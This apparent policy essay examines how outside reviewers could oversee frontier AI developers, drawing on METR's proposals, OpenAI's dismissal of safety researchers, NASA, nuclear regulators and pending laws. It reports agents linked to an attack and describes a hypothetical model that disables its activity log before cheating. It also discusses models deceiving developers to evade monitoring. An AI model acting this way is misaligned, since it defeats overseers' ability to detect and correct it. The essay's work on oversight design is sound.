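METR's early agreements gave it almost none of these protections. In a post clarifying its role, METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal agreement that its findings would affect a release.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed terms for investigating such incidents. Companies would systematically record cases in which agents defied human intentions and thoroughly investigate the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted the researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, examine training data and interview staff.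 A narrower investigation could first give the public the basic facts.

These terms go well beyond what OpenAI gave the investigators in August, when they couldn't query the main model. But somebody has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. If the company decides, it can keep an awkward case from being investigated by recording it as minor. A seconded reviewer who could read the whole record and open an investigation herself would make this harder.

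METR's October 14 proposal dealt more directly with interviews and publication. According to CNA, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication matters because a company can weaken a report by holding it until the model is obsolete. A public letter from evaluators, which Reuters says more than 200 researchers have signed, also asks for protection from retaliation.

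In return, METR protects developers' confidential information. It gives unreleased models codenames and makes a separate secret copy of its software for each evaluation, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It also praises staff who handle secrets carefully and encourages them to report possible slips in a dedicated Slack channel. Developers have less reason to refuse an evaluator access if it works this way, although no procedure can make a reviewer forget what she has read.

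As The Decoder and CNA describe them, neither proposal would let an evaluator delay a training run. METR may have judged that companies would refuse to grant this power, or that it belongs to a government. Publishing reports promptly would give evaluators some influence over the company, but only once a report was out.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews are useful only if employees think it is safe to speak. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and reported that OpenAI accused them of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organization.

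Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

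OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives mistakes made in good faith, and generally keeps employment matters private (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled. Much of what both sides say could be true. OpenAI might have dismissed Korbak for giving METR something that its rules prohibited, and he might have thought his role allowed it. In his newsletter article *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He accepts that OpenAI may have legal and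 ethical reasons for its silence.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals can discourage other employees. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside organizations. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it has little reason to refuse.

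A secondment contract could turn that request into a rule. Anything an employee told the seconded reviewer through an agreed channel would count as authorized, even if confidential, because the reviewer would have to keep it secret too. The company could still discipline someone who sent files to a friend. Before dismissing an employee who had recently spoken to the reviewer, it would have to show its evidence to the outside body. This would sometimes delay a justified dismissal, but it would also let the company show somebody independent that it had good grounds.

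### How NASA separated safety from the schedule

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission criticized NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for money, though it had expected to find a vigorous safety organization. Safety engineers who objected too often were therefore making trouble for the people who funded their work.

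The Board proposed an independent technical authority that would get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule. The list of its powers, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, was long:

- It would set the technical standards, and nobody else could grant a waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting one.
- It would run the systems for analyzing and reporting hazards.
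- It would decide what counted as an anomaly.
- It would check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch.

The power to define an anomaly might have mattered most. In October 2002, another shuttle had lost a large piece of foam from the same area of its fuel tank. The program chose not to classify this as an anomaly that it had to resolve before flying again, and Columbia launched three months later. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

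NASA could not fly again until it had a detailed plan for the new authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted annual progress reports, presumably because NASA's good intentions had faded after Challenger. NASA started by creating an Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) describes as drawing on experts from across the country to test, analyze and review problems independently. Engineers could take their doubts to the center, but it could not grant or refuse waivers.

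In 2005 NASA gave that authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers called warrant holders. Within about two years it had replaced them with a system based in the engineering departments of its regional centers. Those engineers were closer to the work, and their line of authority was still separate from the program managers'. But they worked with the program every day, so NASA had given up some of the distance the Board wanted.

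An independent task group later found that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to the technology site BTW Media. But the recommendation on the technical authority required only a plan, so this finding couldn't show whether the authority would work. The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the shuttles to redesign the tank again.

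A better test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against the next shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Both officials recorded their objections but did not try to block the flight, and the shuttle returned safely.

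The shuttle could have returned safely by luck, so its return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But the warning had reached the head of the agency before launch, and he had to take responsibility for rejecting it. The engineers' request for pictures of Columbia's wing never reached that level.

### One finding under a duty to report

Suppose Ines is a seconded reviewer watching a 12-week training run. In week 6 she compares checkpoints and finds that the model now switches off its activity log before cheating in one out of 100 task attempts, up from one in 1,000 in week 2. The company's alarm goes off at one in 50, so nobody else has noticed.

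If Ines has only a duty to report, she tells the company's head of safety and her outside employer the same day. The training team thinks a faulty test explains the increase and plans to repair it before the next run. Her employer writes to the company's board, which meets two weeks later, in week 8 of the run. The company redacts the rates from her published report because they reveal something about how it trains its models.

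The warning has changed nothing, even though nobody has broken the contract. Bank supervisors had a similar problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed with 31 of their findings unresolved. The easiest improvement would be to require a senior executive to answer Ines in writing within two days and to sign any decision to continue. One identifiable person would then have to accept the risk, as Griffin did in 2006.

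### The same finding with a veto

Now suppose Ines can stop the run until she is satisfied. She stops it that afternoon, and training stays paused while the staff investigate. The head of training tells her that every idle day costs millions, the engineers who taught her to read the logs are angry with her, and she has to face them all again tomorrow. Boeing's delegated reviewers worked under this kind of pressure.

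After four days the engineers offer a plausible explanation, and Ines lets the run continue. If the model later does serious damage, the company can say that the independent reviewer approved it. Ines would share the blame, which gives her a reason to defend her decision instead of looking for what she missed. The company's staff may also check less carefully if they expect her to catch what they overlook.

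A veto still has one large advantage, which is that Ines could force a pause when the company has a financial reason to refuse one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-day pause costs $15 million and there is a 5% chance that she has found a real danger that the company would fix during the pause. The pause is worth its cost if the harm would exceed $300 million, because 5% of $300 million is $15 million. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, it has a financial reason to pause only when the total exceeds $3 billion. If the harm falls between those figures, the public would want a pause, but the company would save money by refusing.

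Ines's incentives are also imperfect. She might stop training too readily, because she doesn't pay the $15 million, and people would blame her for a disaster but hardly notice a run that went well. Her power to pause therefore needs limits. She could halt a run for three days on her own authority, perhaps twice a year, and only her outside employer could extend the pause. That employer doesn't have to work beside the angry engineers, and it can ask other experts whether the finding makes sense.

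When the pause ends, the executive still has to sign the decision to resume. Ines does not sign anything, and the contract should say that her decision not to pause a run never counts as approval of that run.

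## What do laws and company policies require?

A developer can accept every term that would protect Ines and still decline to renew her contract. A law could remove that choice, but as of December 2026 no American law in force requires outside review of the most capable AI models. Illinois will be the first state to require it, starting in 2028. The European Union's regulator can already examine a model itself.

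| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reviews, and who chooses them | What they may see | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | When the Commission has grounds to investigate |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it obeys the Act | Outside evaluators whom the developer chooses, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access | Before release |
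| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody from outside | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Nobody from outside | – | – |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | An outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Necessary documents, without redactions | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | For the largest developers, a licensed verifier whom the developer chooses | Documents, staff and systems | At least every six months |
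| White House Accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not specified |

### The European Commission's power to test models

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when a company's documents leave it in doubt, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The developer doesn't choose these experts and can't dismiss them. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

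But this power to investigate doesn't put a reviewer inside a company before something looks wrong. The EU leaves routine outside review to its code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can show it complies with the Act by signing the code, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A framework is the company's own account of how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks.

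The code expects signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company has a lot of influence over whether they apply. It could stress how little a new model differs from the last one, as Boeing did with MCAS, or offer terms so poor that no good evaluator accepts them.

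The code also doesn't define "appropriate" access precisely. According to Charnock and colleagues, the term can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify which methods each requires. NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required, because companies can show compliance without signing the code.

### Disclosure in California and New York

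SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers both the models they sell and the models they use internally. Covering internal models matters because OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

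Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for the requirement in both states without success. The public therefore relies on what developers say about themselves, and on employees who come forward if it isn't true. In California, employees with safety responsibilities can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

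### Illinois's yearly auditor

The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires some developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

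The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The access rule doesn't mention interviews with staff or the use of internal systems. The terms of METR's contract with Anthropic give METR much deeper access than an Illinois auditor will be legally entitled to.

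The developer must publish the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, which would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in AI evaluation reports. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so officials may have no better basis than the public for judging whether a redaction was necessary.

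A larger weakness is that the developer largely sets the standard it is audited against. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law, which mostly means writing and publishing a framework and keeping to it. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance at a company whose framework lets it release almost anything.

The law requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. That interval is longer than the 60 days that passed at OpenAI between the agents' first note and the attack.

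The attack might not have triggered the law's 72-hour rule for reporting a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued past the deadline about whether the attack met that condition.

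The law doesn't define the financial interests it bans, so it's unclear whether Accenture's ties to Anthropic would rule it out as an auditor. Accenture might qualify if a financial interest means only owning shares, but it shouldn't if the term includes a valuable partnership.

### The FRONTIER Act

As introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

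This verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and not just whether it had followed its own rules. It could see staff and systems as well as documents. Several provisions deal with problems that evaluators have had under their contracts:

- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for softer wording before officials see it.
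- The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the plan is good enough.
- If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has seven days to report it.
- An official at the Commerce Department can read the unredacted report and rule on whether a redaction is too broad.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier gives the warning and the Secretary makes the decision, a separation that a good secondment contract would also include. But the threshold is very high, because a catastrophic risk is defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If Ines found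 that a model had begun switching off its activity log, she probably couldn't show that such a risk was imminent, so she would have no way under this law to pause the run while she investigated.

The bill also counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone skilled at finding deception in a model has no special ability to estimate its benefits to medicine or the economy, and a developer could answer almost any finding by promising larger benefits.

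The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. The original text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On November 19, Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two main sponsors, released an outline of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of that version wasn't public at the end of November.

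Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, hopes the House will pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. If the House doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is still unclear what the party will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

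### What companies and governments have agreed voluntarily

In the White House Accord, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the word "or", a company could meet this pledge by hiring a firm to check its paperwork, without ever letting an external evaluator test a model.

Companies didn't promise much more in their own frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which the staff checking whether a process works are not those who run it. Most also hedged their commitments on major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider", and didn't make clear who had the final decision.

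These scores are for written commitments, so a company could do more or less than it promises. The criteria also build on a risk management scheme that one of the study's authors helped write, so a company that preferred another approach would lose points. A fairer benchmark, also in the study, is a company that adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% for governance, which includes audit.

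Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further by signing contracts with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has added safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. These are improvements, but a company can end a contract or rewrite its framework. Illinois's law would at least require a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a major change to its framework.

Governments also have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release by agreement with the developers. Their staff don't depend on a developer for their pay, and they can consult government weapons experts whom a nonprofit may not be able to reach. But like METR, they need the developer's permission, and they can get just as little time. Vedomosti reports that the FRONTIER Act would establish CAISI by law with $100 million a year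 from 2027 to 2029. More money would let CAISI run more tests, but it would need a legal right of access to the models to decide when to run them.

A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers couldn't choose a more lenient reviewer, but the test might still happen only just before sale.

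### What a law can do that a contract can't

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. An evaluator with a legal right to a document can ask for it without worrying that the company won't invite them back.

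A law can also let someone other than the developer assign reviewers, which a private contract can do only if the developer agrees. Taking assignment away from the reviewed company was one of the main changes in the Gujarat experiment, but neither Illinois's law nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced does this. Licensing would exclude obviously unfit verifiers, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

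Contract penalties rarely hurt a large developer, and penalties in state laws may not either. The Illinois bill that the state Senate passed sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages more than $3 million a week. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million, but each day counts as a new violation, so obstructing a verifier for a year could cost $365 million.

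Finally, a law can protect people who speak to reviewers, even if their employment contracts forbid it. The Illinois Senate's version protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. It therefore might not protect an employee in the position of OpenAI's dismissed researchers. Adding the auditor to the list of permitted recipients would be an easy improvement.

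A law could protect the reviewer's right to publish in the same way. Illinois law requires the developer to publish the audit report, so it can't withhold a bad one, but the auditor has no separate right to publish if the developer cuts too much from the report.

### Aging rules, procedural audits and scarce auditors

AI changes faster than legislatures do. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a part of the FRONTIER Act that would limit state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

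The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill adapts better in other respects, since officials would have to review the rules for frameworks every year and could revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete.

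A yearly audit can also become mere form-checking, as government oversight of aircraft makers' delegated reviewers sometimes did. The risk is greatest if the auditor only has to confirm that a company followed its own vague framework. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to judge whether the safeguards work. That makes the audit more useful but harder, and few people are qualified to do it.

MultiState notes that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's passage to prepare. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty wouldn't begin until a year after the government licensed the first verifier with capacity to take a client, so a shortage of verifiers could postpone it indefinitely. Licensed verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Few organizations would take the work without some protection like this,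 but it would make losing their license the main penalty for careless work.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, expects a competitive market to attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

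Competition should bring in more reviewers, but it will make them stricter only if strictness wins them work. Gujarat's audit firms also competed for work, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers some reason to be strict, because they could lose their licenses for approving a model whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate. That threat is weaker for dangers that may not appear for years. Assigning verifiers to developers would remove the reward for leniency, even if there were only a handful of verifiers.

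## Who could review a single dominant AGI project?

The American laws and bills on outside review assume that several developers compete and that a reviewer can work for more than one of them. Those conditions could change if one company or government gets far ahead in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people. The leading project might also be secret.

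### Nowhere else to go

If one project dominated AGI development, most people who understood the leading system would work for that project. Outsiders could study older or weaker models, but what they learned would become less useful as the project pulled ahead. They would also have no similarly capable system from another developer to compare with the leading one. In 2026, by contrast, METR could still examine the most capable internal models of four companies in one study.

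A single dominant project could also refuse reviewers more easily. If OpenAI turns an evaluator away, they can still work at Anthropic, but if the only leading project did so, they would have no similar system to test. If Ines were a seconded reviewer there, she might have the only job of its kind, which would give her a strong reason to keep it. Secrecy could also take away her right to publish, the main power that outside reviewers have now.

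If a company ran the project, a government regulator would still be outside it, though the government might come to depend on the company for defense. If the government ran the project, the regulator and the project could both answer to the same president. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, with reporting by ProPublica, describes how this can affect even the NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, which has a tradition of independence. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed an NRC member who had spoken out about the agency's independence. At a meeting that summer, a lawyer working for the Energy Department told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

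*AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI progress accelerated enough. This is speculative, and the paper also lists milder outcomes, such as competitors soon catching up. But it is a good reason to choose the reviewers early, because a project that powerful might be able to refuse review.

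### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Safety Board

The best evidence on reviewing a secret state project comes from nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons program, and from the 1950s it also both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons work went to another agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

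The split gave civilian plants a separate regulator but left the weapons plants without one. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* describes a 40-year history of pollution and health problems at secret sites from Washington state to South Carolina. Press reports in the 1980s led Congress to investigate, and in 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

A state AGI project could escape review, as the weapons plants did, if a government set up a regulator for AI companies but exempted its own secret work. Reporters eventually learned about the contaminated soil and water around the plants, but a model that had learned to deceive its developers might leave no evidence for them to find.

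### A board that can advise but not order

The Safety Board is part of the executive branch but independent of the Energy Department. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that the Board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites with about 90 staff. Ten of the staff were resident inspectors, who watched daily operations at five of the sites and wrote weekly reports to the Board.

The Board can make formal recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must accept or reject in writing, with published reasons. It can also require the Secretary to report on a safety problem by a deadline. It can't write safety rules, fine anyone or order a change.

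These powers make ignoring the Board embarrassing, but the department can still do it. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The Board responded by requiring yearly reports on safety improvements there. The report due in April 2026 didn't arrive, and the Board had no power to penalize the department.

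### Two disputes over access

By law, the department must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. But in 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which restricted that access. Defense Daily reported that the Board's technical director warned the order could reduce the number of facilities open to the Board by about 70%. In April 2019, a Board member said the department had twice shut the Board's staff out of meetings at one site (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

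GAO found that the order included restrictions that weren't in the law. Congress clarified the Board's rights in December 2019, and the department replaced the order six months later. The department refused no access requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. The Board's legal right to access was effective, but only after more than a year and with Congress's help.

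The dispute resumed in 2026. On March 10, two senior department officials told field managers not to give the Board draft safety standards or other material from internal deliberations. Managers who thought a request might exceed the Board's authority had to send it to headquarters before providing anything. The Board's letter of protest, DNFSB (2026), includes the full instructions.

The officials argued that the Board is only an advisory body and that the president and the Secretary need to keep their deliberations confidential. They also correctly noted that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's functions, but they left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any information about the weapons that it needs for its other work. The Board also says that Congress had already confirmed its right to see deliberative material, as long as the Board doesn't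 publish it.

The Board's staff had begun to review electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. On March 11, the department's weapons agency stopped cooperating while it considered whether the Board had authority over the subject. In July, the Board told Congress that it still hadn't been able to do the review (DNFSB, 2026). It called its access problems "the most significant in its history" and listed eight explicit refusals in six months.

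The Board noted that the department was restricting access just as it was increasing production and rewriting its safety rules. An AGI project in a hurry would face similar pressure, and its managers could also delay a review by questioning the reviewer's authority. Someone outside the project should settle such disputes, and the reviewer should keep her access until they are settled.

In November, Neugeboren reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) that the Board still lacked full access to the department's nuclear site in Nevada.

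### Empty seats

By August 2026 only one of the Board's five seats was filled, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), on the activist site nuclear-news. Without a quorum, the Board couldn't issue formal recommendations, and some department officials then cited this as a reason for not answering its requests. Administrations of both parties had left seats empty, so a government can weaken a reviewer through neglect as well as hostility.

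A government can also replace reviewers with people it prefers. Local groups used to nominate their own representatives to the citizens' board that advises on the cleanup of Hanford, a heavily contaminated former weapons site in Washington state. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the White House will now choose the members.

A law setting up reviewers for an AGI project could prevent some of this. For example, it could let the legislature fill any seat the president left empty for 90 days, and let the remaining members keep issuing findings in the meantime.

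Even a weakened board can be useful. When a government shutdown forced the Department of Energy to send home most of the federal staff at its nuclear weapons agency, contractors kept running nuclear operations and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board kept overseeing them (DNFSB, 2026). The Board must also tell Congress twice a year what the department has refused to show it. In September, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators protested about the obstruction (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026).

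A secret AGI project could accept a similar duty. Its reviewers could publish how many of their requests the project had refused without revealing what they had asked for. If even the project's existence were secret, they could give the list of refused requests to legislators with security clearances.

### Naval Reactors

The Safety Board has no authority over the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. A single office, Naval Reactors, both runs the naval reactor program and oversees its safety. It directly supervises the two laboratories that develop the reactors, according to NNSA's *About... Office of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, and its headquarters engineers set the technical requirements.

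Headquarters also keeps representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. These representatives report to headquarters, not to the managers they watch. Contractors usually need written approval from headquarters to depart from a requirement. In 2003 headquarters had about 380 staff, roughly half of them technical, and was responsible for 103 reactors. The director serves for eight years, which gives the program unusual continuity.

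This arrangement avoids several of the Safety Board's problems. The representatives don't have to argue about access, and headquarters can order a change. In 2003, the office's officials pointed to 55 years of successful operation.

But Naval Reactors is an example of good in-house review, so it isn't a model for outside review. If the director made a bad decision, the representatives would report their doubts to that same person. The office also favors conservative designs with ample safety margins, while an AGI project would build something new every few months. Naval Reactors officials have themselves warned that their methods may not work in organizations with a different mission or culture. An AGI project would do well to copy the representatives' separate reporting line, but it would still need reviewers its director didn't control.

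Naval Reactors also helped the Safety Board by training some of its members and technical staff, who learned about reactors in one program and then reviewed another. If there were only one AGI project, its future reviewers might have nowhere to train except the project itself.

### Who could send the reviewers?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asks whether Western countries should combine their work on AGI. Hadshar and Davidson find the answer very unclear but tentatively guess that combining it would be bad, because it would concentrate power. They recommend trying to make either outcome go better instead of pushing for a single project. Planning who would review such a project fits that advice, since the plan would be useful even to people who hope the project is never created.

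Several kinds of reviewer could answer to someone other than the project's leaders:

| Reviewers | Whom they would answer to | What they would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board of outside experts with security clearances | The board, which reports to the legislature | Permanent staff and a public voice | The government can leave seats empty |
| Staff sent by the legislature | A committee that includes the opposition | Independence from the president or prime minister | The majority may want the project to hurry |
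| Staff sent by allied governments | Their own governments | A view from countries that share the danger | They may stay quiet to keep receiving secrets |
| Experts from companies that fell behind | An outside body that employs them | Experience of building similar systems | Their knowledge goes out of date |

GAO's work on Order 140.1 shows that a legislature's reviewers can examine a secret program. Its staff visited Los Alamos, Pantex and the Savannah River Site, interviewed people on both sides and published a conclusion that the Energy Department didn't want. But GAO was judging whether an order was consistent with a law. A legislature would need technical experts to determine whether a model is deceiving its developers, and it would have to hire them before the project employed nearly all of them.

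Experts from former rivals could fill that gap for a while. They would be most useful in the first year or two, when the project's methods still resembled the ones they had used. They could also train other reviewers during that time.

Allied governments would have more influence if they helped to run the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty for such a project, which he tentatively considers feasible and desirable. Each member country could send its own reviewers as a condition of contributing money or computer chips. The reviewers would still need a right to talk to one another, because otherwise the project could give each country a different account.

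Another proposal would limit the single project to the first stage of training, under close monitoring. Several private companies would then develop the resulting model further and sell it. Reviewers could compare the companies' versions and would have other places to work, but they would still have only one project to examine for the first stage.

A finding would be harder to suppress if several teams with different employers reviewed the project. If each of three teams independently has a 50% chance of reporting a serious fault, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will report it. But if the project hides the same logs from all three, they may all miss the fault. Each team should therefore choose its own samples, and the project shouldn't know in advance what any team will examine.

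### Would more reviewers mean more leaks?

People who favor a single project often argue that it would be easier to keep secure, because fewer people would know how to build the most dangerous systems. Critics reply that a combined project might employ as many people as the separate ones did. In either case, reviewers would add to the number of people with that knowledge.

Reviewers add more to the risk of a leak when fewer people already know the secret. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and adding 20 reviewers raises it to 64%. If only 50 employees know it, the same 20 reviewers raise the chance from 4.9% to 6.8%, an increase of more than a third. A large project therefore can't reasonably cite leaks as a reason to keep a small review team from seeing what many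 of its staff already know, but it has a better case for withholding a secret that only a few of them know.

The calculation treats a reviewer as no more likely to leak than an employee. That is reasonable for someone with the same clearance who uses the same secure computer, but not for a reviewer whose own government wants the technology. Allied governments might pressure their reviewers to leak it, and a hostile government almost certainly would.

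Reviewers also don't need to be able to take every secret with them. They could test the model on the project's own machines without being able to copy its weights. If a training method is short enough to remember, two or three reviewers could examine it and give the rest of the team only their conclusions. The rest would have to trust the two or three who saw the method, so those reviewers should come from different employers.
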